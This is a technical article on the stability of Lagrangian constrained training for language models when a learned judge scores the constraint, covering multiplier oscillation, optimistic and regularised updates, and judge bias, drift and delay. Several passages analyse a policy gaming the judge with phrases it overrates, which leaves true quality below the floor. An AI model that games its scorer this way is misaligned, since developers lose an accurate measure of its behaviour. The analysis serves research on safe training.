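# Stability of Lagrangian constrained training when the constraint is scored by a learned judge

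## How a multiplier holds a floor, and what changes when a judge measures it

Constrained training optimizes a model for one measure while keeping a second measure above a set level, the constraint floor. The Lagrangian form adds the second measure to the training objective with an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier. The weight rises while the model is below the floor and falls while it is above, so developers don't have to guess the right weight in advance. For language models, the constraint is often on helpfulness or harmlessness, which can't be measured directly, so developers use a second learned model, a judge, to score it. The multiplier then adjusts according to the judge's scores, even when they are wrong.

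### A floor of 7 out of 10

Suppose a developer trains a language model to answer concisely. Very short answers leave useful things out, so the developer adds a condition: a judge rates every answer for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and the average rating must be 7 or more. As a constrained problem this reads

maximise over θ: E[R(x, y)]

subject to: E[J(x, y)] ≥ 7

Here x is a prompt from the training set and y is an answer from the policy, the model in training, whose adjustable parameters are θ. R(x, y) is the reward for concision: minus the answer's length in hundreds of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. J(x, y) is the judge's rating, and E stands for the average over prompts and answers. The Lagrangian folds the condition into the objective:

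𝓛(θ, λ) = E[R(x, y)] + λ (E[J(x, y)] − 7), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ sets how much one point of helpfulness is worth in units of R. At λ = 0.5, one more point is worth half a unit of R, or 50 extra tokens. The goal of training is a point where θ maximises 𝓛 and λ minimises it. When the average rating is below 7, the bracket is negative, so increasing λ lowers 𝓛; when the average is above 7, decreasing λ lowers it. At a solution, either the average is exactly 7, or it is above 7 and λ is zero.

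Training approaches that point by alternating two steps.

Primal update: θ ← θ + η_θ ∇_θ 𝓛(θ, λ)

Dual update: λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ (7 − Ĵ))

The primal update holds λ fixed and adds η_θ ∇_θ 𝓛 to the parameters. The dual update changes λ by η_λ times the shortfall of Ĵ below the floor, where Ĵ is the judge's mean rating on the latest batch of answers. The ratio of the step sizes, r = η_λ/η_θ, sets how fast the multiplier moves relative to the policy.

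With invented ratings, a starting value of λ = 0.20 and η_λ = 0.5, five dual updates run as follows.

| Update | Mean rating Ĵ | 7 − Ĵ | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 0.6 | +0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 0.4 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 7.2 | −0.2 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 7.6 | −0.6 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 7.8 | −0.8 | −0.40 | 0 (cut off at zero) |

The rating keeps climbing after it passes 7 because λ is still 0.60 after the third update, so the policy gains as much reward from one rating point as from cutting 60 tokens. λ is a running sum of past shortfalls, so it falls gradually. After the fifth update, the policy is rewarded only for concision. The next primal updates will shorten the answers regardless of the effect on the rating, which will drop below 7, and λ will start to rise again. These swings may die out or persist, depending on the step sizes and the shape of the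 problem.

In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) address nearly the same problem for mathematical reasoning. They minimize the length budget while keeping performance at or above a threshold, which is 0.8 in their main experiment. They measure performance with a rule that checks the answer, so they don't need a learned judge. They also replace the continuously changing multiplier with a two-position switch because, they argue, the continuous one needs carefully tuned learning rates and a long run. *LACONIC* (2026) swaps the objective and the constraint, maximizing task reward within an average token budget.

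A general version, with several floors and one multiplier for each, comes from Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. As is usual in this field, they add a penalty β·KL, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the model before this stage of training. With that penalty and λ held fixed, the best conceivable policy has an exact formula. In the concise-answer case it is

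π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp[(R(x, y) + λ J(x, y)) / β]

where π_ref is the reference model. Take two answers of equal length, one of which the judge rates a point higher. If β = 0.1, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the odds of the higher-rated answer by e, about 2.7. A real network cannot jump to this formula, since it can reach only the policies that its parameters allow, and so practical methods fall back on the alternating steps.

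### Where a judge's score comes from

The oldest kind of judge in language-model training is the reward model. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer fits a scoring function to their choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that answer y_w beats answer y_l at

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(S(y_w) − S(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

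A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Fitting adjusts S to minimise the average of −log σ(S(y_w) − S(y_l)) over all recorded choices.

The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 3 to every score leaves each probability unchanged. For this reason, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero before estimating them. A reward model's scores are even less determined. Annotators compare answers to one prompt at a time, so adding a different constant for each prompt would fit the data equally well. A floor of 7 on such a scale means nothing until someone ties the scale to something outside it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) identifies a main weakness of such models as the difficulty of setting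 a trustworthy acceptance threshold from relative scores.

A cost model scores harm instead of merit, so the constraint becomes a ceiling instead of a floor. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains its cost model on two kinds of annotation. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers by harmfulness, as for a reward model, and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. The loss contains the usual pairwise term plus −log σ(s·C(y)) for each answer, where C is the cost and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The extra term pushes the cost of harmful answers above zero and that of harmless ones below it. Zero therefore marks the border between safe and unsafe, which gives a ceiling at zero a meaning. Distance from zero has no such meaning, so an average cost of −2 does not translate into a share of harmful answers.

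A prompted judge is a general language model given a written rubric and asked for a number. It needs no preference data, and its scale comes from the rubric's wording and the model's training. That scale can make it hard to set a useful floor. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), ratings of single answers bunched near the top of the range and often tied. If nearly every answer gets an 8 or a 9, a floor of 7 never binds and λ stays at zero.

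Some projects require similarity to a reference text and measure it by cosine similarity. An encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers, maps both texts to vectors a and b, and the score is a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Unlike a token count, this score depends on the encoder's training data, which determines which texts get similar vectors. The encoder may place a sentence and its negation close together because they share most of their words. Freezing the encoder keeps the score for a given pair of texts from changing, but it doesn't correct existing errors.

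*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) separates the judge's two jobs in the training loop. The policy step compares several answers to one prompt, so the judge has to rank them correctly. The dual update compares the judge's mean score with the floor, so the level of the scores has to be right too. Getting one right does not ensure the other, and tests of judges mostly measure the ranking. For example, three answers with harm probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.4. Cubing the probabilities keeps the ranking but lowers the mean to 0.18, which could make a violated ceiling on harm appear satisfied.

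### A judge compared with a token count

A judge adds measurement error that a token count does not. Counting an answer's tokens twice gives the same number, so although the batch average varies with the prompts, the counting itself adds no error. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models 50 times each which of two answers was better, on 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and on one question 56% did. The paired answers were deliberately close in quality, so this is near the worst case. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran an unchanged judge on 500 prompts. The aggregate score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. In a Lagrangian loop, the dual update uses an average, in which much of this noise cancels, but the policy step uses individual scores and gets all of it.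 Averaging cancels only independent errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that juries of repeated samples add little when the errors correlate.

A judge can be biased and return the same wrong number every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore scores a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with human raters. Judges can favor an answer for its position. In Yagubyan's data, GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict went to the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. Judges can also favor long answers, and Yang and colleagues found that stronger judges reduce this bias but do not remove it. In the concise-answer case, length bias works against the objective. As the answers shorten, the judge scores them lower for being short, λ rises, and the policy uses extra tokens to recover helpfulness it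 had not lost.

**Exploitability.** A policy can lower its token count only by writing fewer tokens, but it can raise a judge's rating either by writing better answers or by using phrases and formats that the judge overrates. The multiplier strengthens the incentive to exploit the judge, because a long spell under the floor drives λ up and increases the reward for every extra point, however the policy gained it. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, list protection against over-optimising an inaccurate reward model among the purposes of the KL penalty. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, looked for gains specific to one judge over six rounds and found none of moderate or large size, but six rounds put far less optimisation pressure on a judge than a training run of thousands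 of updates.

**Change over time.** A token count stays the same from year to year if the tokeniser does, but a judge changes when its provider replaces it. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had two language models review scientific submissions, each in an earlier and a later version. The share of accepted papers fell by 52 points for one pair of versions and 53 for the other, and no paper moved up. Zhang and Yang show that judge drift need not be a uniform shift. Between two versions of Qwen, ratings became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, while the newer of two versions of Mistral-Small gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score. Under a multiplier, a change in leniency has the same effect as moving the floor unannounced. If the judge gives nearly everything the same score, the policy has almost no influence on the rating: λ sinks to zero if that score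 is above the floor, and climbs for as long as training lasts if it is below. Neither audit used a multiplier, so these consequences are inferred from the update rule rather than observed.

A judge with frozen weights can also become less accurate through distribution shift, when training moves the policy's answers away from those the judge scored accurately. Han measured a case of this. One frozen scorer overestimated refusals by 0.14 to 0.18 in every quarter of a run. It also underestimated harm by 0.24 early in the run, although its error on harm averaged only −0.02 over the whole run.

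### Three meanings of "stable"

Papers on constrained training use "stable" to mean three different things. The first is that the multiplier stops swinging and settles at some value. The second is last-iterate convergence, meaning that the final policy itself approaches a solution. Li and colleagues stress that standard primal-dual methods in general guarantee this only for the average of all the policies from training, whereas developers deploy the last one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that developers can't usefully average a large model's parameters. The third meaning, the one users would care about, is that real helpfulness, as careful human raters would score it, stays above the floor.

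The multiplier can settle and the policy can converge while the answers are still worse than the developer asked for. Let H be the average score that careful human raters would give, and suppose that the judge's average, Ĵ, is H + 0.8. The multiplier settles at a positive value only when Ĵ = 7, and human raters would then give 6.2. In general, the resting point is H = 7 − b, where b is the judge's bias at that policy, and the training curves do not show b.

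Han derives the same relation for a ceiling and tests it on a vision-language model, allowing harmful help on at most 10% of harmful requests. Three runs used a scorer's probabilities unmodified. Three more used the cubed probabilities in the penalty and the dual update, which preserves the ranking but understates the level. With cubed scores, the multiplier peaked below 0.6, then returned to zero and stayed there. Harm on held-out adversarial prompts averaged 12.2%, against 7.5% with the unmodified scores. A multiplier resting at zero looks stable in a plot, even though harm here was above the ceiling. With inflated scores, the multiplier climbed to its cap of 10 and harm came out at 7.1%, a figure set by the cap rather than by the 10% ceiling.

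The comparison between 12.2% and 7.5% is more reliable than the one between 12.2% and the 10% ceiling, because the ceiling applied to training prompts and the harm rates come from different, adversarial prompts. A separate language model assigned the harm labels, and it agreed well with a human annotator on 200 responses (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect). The runs lasted only 80 steps, too few to establish that the policy had converged. Still, in all three repetitions, the multiplier settled while the constraint remained unsatisfied.

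### Individual failures under an average

Even with a perfect judge, a constraint on the average score allows some bad answers. Nine answers rated 7.5 and one rated 2.5 average exactly 7, so with a floor of 7 the dual update leaves the multiplier unchanged. This flexibility is useful for limiting length, and *LACONIC* deliberately uses an average budget so that olympiad problems can take more tokens than simple arithmetic. In safety training, it is a weakness. Peng and colleagues give the example of two answers with costs −10 and 5, which average −2.5 even though the second answer is unsafe. They also trained a model whose average cost was below the limit from the start, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training under the average constraint did not improve its safety further.

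Dai and colleagues first required every possible answer to satisfy the constraint, then relaxed it to an average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version. Peng and colleagues partly restore the strictness by replacing each cost C with max(C, 0), so that a very safe answer no longer offsets a harmful one. This makes the constraint more sensitive to errors in individual scores. For a borderline answer, noise now counts only when it pushes the cost above zero, so errors that would cancel in a plain average instead bias the result upward.

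## Mathematics of the loop with an exact measurement

The multiplier can oscillate even when every measurement of the constraint is exact, because it is a running sum of past shortfalls. Two small models show when these oscillations grow, persist or die out. In both, η is the policy's step size, α is the multiplier's, and r = α/η is their ratio.

### Two variables and no curvature

Li and colleagues use a bilinear problem, the simplest of this kind. With one variable on each side, x for the policy and y for the multiplier, it reads

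min over y, max over x: σxy

The number σ > 0 sets how strongly each variable affects the other. (Their version uses vectors, which amounts to several independent copies of this one.) The solution is x = y = 0. If both variables move at the same time with step α, each update is

x_{t+1} = x_t + ασ y_t

y_{t+1} = y_t − ασ x_t

The eigenvalues z of this update solve (1 − z)² + α²σ² = 0, so z = 1 ± iασ. Each update multiplies the distance from the solution by their magnitude, √(1 + α²σ²), and rotates the pair (x, y) around the solution by their angle. The magnitude is above 1 for every positive step size, because each update moves the pair at a right angle to the line joining it to the solution, which always increases the distance. With α = 0.1 and σ = 1, the pair takes 63 updates to circle the solution once and ends 37% farther from it than it began.

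The average of all the pairs is closer to the solution than the last pair, because points on opposite sides of a lap cancel. If d_0 and d_T are the distances from the solution at the start and after T updates, the average lies within (d_0 + d_T)/(ασT) of the solution. But the average convergence that Li and colleagues attribute to plain methods requires a smaller step for a longer run. With α fixed at 0.1, the last pair after 1,000 updates is 145 times as far from the solution as the first, and even the average is 1.4 times as far. With α = 0.01 and 10,000 updates, the last pair is 1.65 times as far from the solution as the first, but the average is less than 3% as far.

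The order of the updates also affects stability. In the concise-answer example the updates alternate, so each multiplier update uses the policy that has just been updated. The product of the two eigenvalues is then exactly 1, and for small steps the policy and multiplier circle the solution at a roughly constant distance. They no longer spiral outward, but they still do not converge.

### Curvature as damping

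Most objectives have curvature: the return falls faster and faster as the policy moves away from its best point. A KL penalty adds more. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, analyses a model with one policy parameter and a curved return. The paper's application is an agent that bids for online advertising within a daily budget, but the algebra is general:

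maximise −aθ²/2 subject to cθ + b ≤ 0

Here a is the curvature, c is the effect of θ on the constraint, and b is the violation at θ = 0. In the concise-answer case, θ = 0 would be the style that concision alone favours, and b would be that style's shortfall in rating points. The solution is θ* = −b/c, with the multiplier at λ* = ab/c². As long as λ stays above zero, simultaneous updates are

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η(aθ_t + cλ_t)

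λ_{t+1} = λ_t + α(cθ_t + b)

Measured from the solution, each update multiplies the pair (θ, λ) by a step matrix whose first row is (1 − ηa, −ηc) and whose second row is (αc, 1). Its eigenvalues solve

z² − (2 − ηa)z + (1 − ηa + ηαc²) = 0

The last bracket is the product of the two eigenvalues. For small steps the loop is stable exactly when this product is below 1, which means

αc² < a

Curvature takes ηa off the product, and the multiplier's delayed reaction adds ηαc² back. Setting a = 0 brings back the bilinear example, where no step is small enough. The loop oscillates when the eigenvalues are complex, which happens when η²a² < 4ηαc², or

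r > a²/(4c²)

With a = c = 1, η = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the stability condition holds because 0.1 < 1, but r = 100 is far above the oscillation threshold of 0.25. The pair rotates by about c√(ηα) = 0.01 radians per update, so one swing takes 2π/0.01, or about 628 updates. The eigenvalues have size √0.9991, or 0.99955, so each swing is 75% as large as the one before. At these settings, an 80-step run like Han's would cover about an eighth of one swing, and the multiplier could easily appear to drift steadily in one direction.

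Changing only α gives the following results.

| α | r | Updates per swing | Size of a swing relative to the last | Updates to halve a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | no swing | – | 6,150 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 2,011 | 37% | 1,400 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 628 | 75% | 1,540 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 281 | 93% | 2,770 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 199 | 100% | never |
| 1.2 | 1,200 | 181 | 102% | never (it grows) |

A slow multiplier removes the swings but corrects errors slowly. At r = 0.1, a deviation takes four times as long to halve as at r = 100. The table is for simultaneous updates. If the updates alternate, the product of the eigenvalues is 1 − ηa for any α, so the swings in the last two rows still occur but shrink over time.

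Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe the same behaviour in continuous time, following a 1988 analysis by John Platt and Alan Barr. Eliminating the multiplier λ from the two update equations leaves the equation of a damped oscillator. Its damping is ∇²f + λ∇²g, where f is the loss and g is the constraint violation. If the damping is positive, the system settles at a point that satisfies the constraint, but it tends to oscillate on the way. When g is curved, the damping changes with λ, and where g curves downward, a high λ weakens the damping.

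The multiplier lags the violation by a quarter of a cycle, so it peaks when the violation returns to zero. Stooke and colleagues show this lag in a simulated robot task. They correct for it with PID control, which increases the damping by adding a term proportional to the current violation.

### Slow multipliers in theory, fast ones in code

Convergence proofs for constrained reinforcement learning have usually relied on a multiplier that moves more slowly than the policy. Baelde traces the argument to Vivek Borkar's theory of two timescales. If λ barely moves, the policy has time to reach its best response to it, which is θ = −cλ/a in the quadratic model. Putting that response into the dual update gives

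λ_{t+1} = λ_t + α(b − c²λ_t/a)

The only remaining variable is λ, and each update closes a fraction αc²/a of its remaining gap to λ*. λ cannot overshoot while that fraction is below 1. In the formal theorem, both step sizes shrink during training, and the multiplier's step size shrinks faster, so r tends to zero.

The theorem requires only that the two step sizes be separated, so either variable can be the slow one. Borkar's 2005 constrained algorithm made the multiplier the slowest variable, and later work kept that order. Some language-model methods go further and optimise the policy almost fully before each dual update, which Li and colleagues note can take a lot of computation. A slow multiplier also makes training less safe because, as Stooke and colleagues point out, the policy may violate the constraint for many updates before the penalty takes full effect.

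Public code does the opposite. Baelde lists the default step sizes in three safe reinforcement learning codebases as of August 2026. All three combine a multiplier with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

| Codebase | Policy step | Multiplier step | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety-starter-agents | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 167 |
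| OmniSafe | 0.0003 | 0.035 | 117 |
| Safe-Policy-Optimization | 0.0003 | 0.035 | 117 |

Baelde attributes the choice to the concern that a slow multiplier would leave the constraint violated for a long time. Because of this choice, the usual convergence theorem does not apply to the default settings.

That does not prove that these loops oscillate. The ratios are upper bounds, because the code updates the multiplier once per batch but takes many policy steps on the same batch. If a = c, though, the policy would have to take 468 steps per multiplier update to bring a ratio of 117 down to the threshold of 0.25. The threshold is a bigger source of uncertainty, because it depends on the units of a and c. At r = 117 the loop oscillates if a/c is below about 22, but a configuration file includes r and not a or c. Optimisers such as Adam also complicate the comparison by rescaling each policy step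 using running statistics of the gradients.

### Optimistic updates

Optimistic primal-dual methods aim to damp the swings without slowing the multiplier. They follow a forecast of the next gradient instead of the current gradient g_t. The simplest forecast is 2g_t − g_{t−1}, which assumes that the latest change will repeat. In the bilinear example with ασ = 0.1, a plain update multiplies the distance from the solution by 1.005, so the distance grows by 37% per lap. An optimistic update eventually multiplies it by 0.995, which shrinks it by 27% per lap. In the multiplier update, the forecast adds α times the latest change in the violation. Over a run, these additions sum to α times the current violation, plus a constant, so the forecast works much like the proportional term in PID control.

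Li and colleagues apply a fuller version to language-model alignment. Their algorithm keeps a predicted policy and multiplier, π and λ, alongside the actual ones, π̂ and λ̂. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Predict the policy: start from π̂_t and take a policy step using the last predicted multiplier, λ_{t−1}. This gives π_t.
2. Predict the multiplier: start from λ̂_t and take a dual step using the scores of the last predicted policy, π_{t−1}. This gives λ_t.
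3. Update the actual policy: return to π̂_t and take the policy step again, this time using λ_t. This gives π̂_{t+1}.
4. Update the actual multiplier: return to λ̂_t and take the dual step again, using the scores of π_t. This gives λ̂_{t+1}.

Each policy step maximises the Lagrangian minus a KL penalty for moving away from π̂_t. The predictions only provide better gradients for the last two steps.

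Their main theorem covers policies that can assign any probabilities to answers, without the limits of a neural network. It assumes that some policy clears every floor by a positive margin, a requirement known as Slater's condition. It also assumes that every score lies between −R_max and R_max, and that the reference model has full support, meaning that it gives every possible answer a probability of at least p_min > 0. Under these assumptions and with suitable step sizes, the authors claim that

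KL(π* ‖ π̂_t) + ‖λ* − λ̂_t‖² ≤ K ρ^(t−1), with ρ < 1

Here K is a constant, and π* and λ* are the solution. The last policy and multiplier would therefore approach the solution at a geometric rate, without averaging. For one floor, scores bounded by 10 and β = 0.1, the formula for ρ gives 30/30.1, so the bound halves about every 208 iterations. With a weaker KL penalty, the bound shrinks more slowly.

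The proof does not fully establish this rate, because the multiplier's part of the rate depends on a lower bound for ‖u + v + w‖² that can fail. When v = 0 and w = −u for nonzero u, the left side of the bound is 0, while the right side, with the constants in the proof, is 13/36 of ‖u‖². The method may still converge as claimed, and the bilinear calculation gives a separate reason to expect some damping.

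For a neural network, the paper claims only that the last policy reaches a neighbourhood of the best policy the network can represent. Its size depends on ε, the average parameter error at each policy step, which comes from sampling and numerical approximation. The residual error is at most 2/(1 − ρ) times a gap whose terms grow with √(ε/p_min) and ε/p_min². The gap vanishes as ε goes to zero, and the paper suggests larger batches to reduce ε.

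For language models, however, p_min is extremely small. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens, so the least likely one has a probability of at most 10^−500. The bound divides by p_min, which makes it useless as an estimate for a real run. The proof also assumes that the set of policies the network can represent is convex, which is generally false for neural networks.

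In the first of two experiments by Li and colleagues, a single prompt has two possible answers, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The constraint limits the rewarded answer to a probability of 0.3, its probability under the reference model. With β = 0.05 and both step sizes at 0.6, the plain method oscillates without converging, while the optimistic method converges.

The stability condition from the quadratic model predicts the plain method's failure. Near the solution, the KL penalty reduces the product of the eigenvalues by 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, but the multiplier's delayed response increases it by 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.21, or about 0.076. Here 0.21 is 0.3 × 0.7, the sensitivity of the probability to the policy's parameter. By the same calculation, simultaneous plain updates would be stable near the solution with a multiplier step below about 0.24. The experiment therefore shows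 that the optimistic method works at a step size where the plain one fails, not that plain updates fail at every step size.

The second experiment trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on about 27,000 prompts, using the reward and cost models released with *Safe RLHF*. It used large step sizes to make the plain method unstable, with 0.00005 for the policy and 0.5 for the multiplier, a nominal ratio of 10,000. The optimistic run ended with the safety constraint satisfied and a competitive reward, while safety deteriorated in the plain run. The optimistic model also scored higher in evaluations of both helpfulness and safety.

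The training code differs from the algorithm in the theorem. It uses PPO for the policy and applies the forecast 2g_t − g_{t−1} only to the multiplier. It also updates log λ instead of λ, so a violation of 0.1 raises λ by about 5% whatever its current value. Learned reward and safety models also scored the final answers, so the reported gains are in judged scores. Those gains were measured at step sizes chosen to be difficult for the plain method.

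### Regularising the multiplier

Another way to damp the loop is to add τλ²/2 to the function that λ minimises. The dual update then shrinks λ slightly each time:

λ_{t+1} = max(0, (1 − ατ)λ_t + α(cθ_t + b))

The KL penalty gives the Lagrangian curvature in the policy, but the Lagrangian is linear in λ without the added regularisation term. Li and colleagues cite a result that plain updates converge geometrically to the solution when a smooth function is strongly curved in both variables and the step sizes are suitable. Regularisation adds the missing curvature in λ, but it also moves the solution. At the new solution, the shrinkage of λ balances the increase caused by the violation, so the constraint stays violated by τλ.

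A third option, the augmented Lagrangian, leaves the solution unchanged. It adds a penalty on the squared violation to the policy's objective. The classical form uses one coefficient, ρ, as both the penalty's weight and the multiplier's step size. In the quadratic model, the penalty raises the curvature from a to a + ρc². Baelde shows that the loop then stays stable for every ρ in the usual range of small steps, but that developers cannot increase the damping without also making the multiplier change faster.

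For the quadratic model with a = b = c = 1, η = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the methods give these results.

| Method | Size of a swing relative to the last | Violation at rest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain updates | 75% | 0 |
| Augmented Lagrangian, ρ = 0.1 | 73% | 0 |
| Optimistic policy and multiplier | 71% | 0 |
| Regularised, τ = 0.01 | 55% | 0.010 |
| Regularised, τ = 0.1 | 2% | 0.091 |

The violation would be 1 with no constraint, so the strongest regularisation almost eliminates the swings but loses 9% of the correction. A developer can tighten the floor by τλ to compensate, but only after learning where λ settles. Optimistic updates keep the exact solution but help little here, because the damping they add is proportional to the product of the two step sizes, which is only 0.0001. They are most useful when the steps are large, as in both of Li and colleagues' experiments.

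### What the theorems assume about the judge

All of these results treat the judge as a fixed function. In Li and colleagues' theorem, each answer has one score, and the policy and multiplier updates use the same scores. The dual update uses the exact average over all prompts and answers, whereas a real training run estimates it from a batch. The error term ε covers only the policy steps, so even the version for neural networks does not account for noise or bias in the dual update's measurement. The quadratic model, as used here, also has the same c and b for both updates, although Baelde's main results concern updates that receive different, time-varying signals.

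The assumption of bounded scores holds automatically for a judge that rates answers from 1 to 10. A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons has no built-in limits on its scores, so a developer might have to clip them to get a usable R_max.

Slater's condition also concerns the judge's scores, not real helpfulness, so an exploitable judge can make it easier to satisfy. The solution π* is the best policy according to those same scores and may rely on answers the judge overrates. Because the reference model has full support, it already gives such answers some probability, however small, and training can increase it.

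## Mathematics of the loop with a biased, late or moving judge

In the quadratic model, θ is the policy's single parameter and cθ + b is the amount by which the average score misses the floor. The calculations so far assumed that the dual update receives this amount exactly and without delay. With a real judge, the scores can be wrong or arrive late, and the scoring standard can change during training. The examples below set a = b = c = 1, so a policy trained without the constraint would miss the floor by one rating point.

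### A constant bias

Suppose the judge overrates every answer by δ points. The dual update is then

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + α(cθ_t + b − δ)

As in the concise-answer example, the multiplier stops moving when the bracket is zero, which leaves a true shortfall, cθ + b, of δ. The multiplier settles at a(b − δ)/c², which is 0.2 when δ = 0.8 and 1 when the judge is unbiased. If δ is at least b, the judge rates even the unconstrained policy at or above the floor, so λ stays at zero and the shortfall stays at b. If the judge instead underrates by δ, the true score ends up δ above the floor, which lowers the policy's performance on its objective.

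The judge's bias changes the resting point but not the step matrix, so the oscillations have the same period and decay at the same rate as with a perfect judge. No choice of step sizes removes the offset. *IGT-OMD* (2026) contains a similar result for learning from delayed feedback, where a constant error ε enters every update and the parameter settles at −ε/C₀, with C₀ the sensitivity. That offset does not depend on the step size or the delay.

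A constant bias affects the loop only through the dual update, because the policy step uses the gradient of the score, which a constant doesn't change. If instead the only error is a wrong sensitivity ĉ in the policy step's gradient, the loop still settles where the true shortfall is zero, but with the multiplier at ab/(cĉ). For example, if ĉ were 50% too high, λ would settle at 0.67 instead of 1, and the policy would still meet the floor exactly.

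The floor is less reliable when both updates use the same inflated scores from the judge. Suppose a fraction k of every judged improvement is spurious because the policy gains it with phrases that the judge overrates. The judged shortfall is cθ + b, while the true one is (1 − k)cθ + b. The loop's equilibrium is θ = −b/c, where the true score is kb below the floor. With k = 0.4 and b = 1, that is 0.4 points. The two shortfalls agree at θ = 0, so a developer who checked the judge only on answers from before the constrained training would find no bias.

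### A judge that drifts steadily

Now let the judge tighten, giving the same answer v points less at each dual update. The judged shortfall becomes cθ_t + b + vt. After the initial swings die out, it settles at a constant value e, which follows in three steps:

1. To hold the judged shortfall constant, θ must fall by v/c per update.
2. For θ to fall at a constant rate, aθ + cλ must stay constant, so λ must rise by av/c² per update.
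3. The dual update raises λ by αe per update, so αe = av/c².

The standing violation is therefore

e = av/(αc²)

The formula for the violation e does not include the policy's step size. With v = 0.0001, the violation is 0.01 points for α = 0.01 and 0.1 points for α = 0.001. Dividing e by v gives the lag in time, a/(αc²), which is 100 and 1,000 updates respectively. The drift rate v is invented for illustration, and these figures do not come from a training run. By the same formula, the fast multipliers in public code have a shorter lag and a smaller violation under drift, though they also swing.

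More general theorems have the same form. In *Running Primal-Dual Gradient Method for Time-Varying Nonconvex Problems* (2018), one part of the bound on the tracking error is proportional to the maximum speed of the moving solution. Another part comes from regularising the multiplier and grows with the distance between the optimal multiplier and the value the regularisation pulls it towards. *Distributed and time-varying primal-dual dynamics via contraction analysis* (2020) treats a moving constraint Ax = b(t) in continuous time. Its bound is a constant divided by the contraction rate, which is the rate at which two runs from different starting points approach each other.

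An algorithm with a built-in model of the drift can remove the lag. *Internal Model-Based Online Optimization* (Bastianello, Carli and Zampieri, 2022) reaches zero tracking error this way on quadratic problems whose linear term changes over time. The equivalent for steady drift in the present model is to add β times the sum of all past violations to the dual update, which lets λ keep rising while the current violation is zero. This second running sum weakens the damping, and for small steps β has to stay below about ηaα, which is 0.00001 for η = 0.001 and α = 0.01. *A Control Theoretical Approach to Online Constrained Optimization* (2023) extends the idea to constrained problems and reports a similar tradeoff, in which more detailed models of the change improve tracking but slow convergence. The method performed well in simulations with moving constraints, although its linear theory does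 not cover them.

All these results concern the policy's distance from the judge's current standard. Reducing that distance can increase the policy's distance from the true floor. If the judge loosens by v per update while careful human raters keep their standard, the judged score stays e above the floor and the true shortfall after t updates is vt − e. With v = 0.0001, the judge loosens by 0.5 points over 5,000 updates, and the true shortfall is about 0.49 points with α = 0.01 and about 0.40 with α = 0.001. The slower multiplier ends closer to the true floor because it tracks the judge less closely. An algorithm with zero tracking error would miss the true floor by the full 0.5 points.

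If the change in the judge is a correction, for example if a retrained judge no longer rewards padding, the policy's lag is an error that a faster multiplier reduces. The judged shortfall settles at a constant whether or not the change is a correction, so a developer needs another measurement of quality to know whether the policy should follow the judge.

### Scores that arrive late

A large judge may return its scores several updates after the policy wrote the answers. Let the dual update use scores that are d updates old, and let the policy settle fully between dual updates, so that θ = −cλ/a. The multiplier's distance from its solution, x, then follows

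x_{t+1} = x_t − (αc²/a) x_{t−d}

Trying x_t = z^t gives z^{d+1} − z^d + αc²/a = 0. At the edge of stability z has size 1, so it can be written e^{iφ}. The imaginary part of the equation then requires φ = π/(2d + 1), and the real part gives the limit:

αc²/a < 2 sin(π/(2(2d + 1)))

*At Stability's Edge* (Giladi, Shpigel Nacson et al., 2019) derives this limit for neural networks trained with outdated gradients. The last line of its appendix omits the factor 2, but the main text includes it, as does a separate derivation for noise-cancelling systems in *Mixed-gradients Distributed Filtered Reference Least Mean Square Algorithm* (2025). Overshoot starts well below the limit, once αc²/a exceeds d^d/(d + 1)^{d+1}, which is 1 when d = 0.

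| Delay d | αc²/a at the stability limit | αc²/a at which overshoot starts | Updates per swing at the stability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.149 | 0.035 | 42 |

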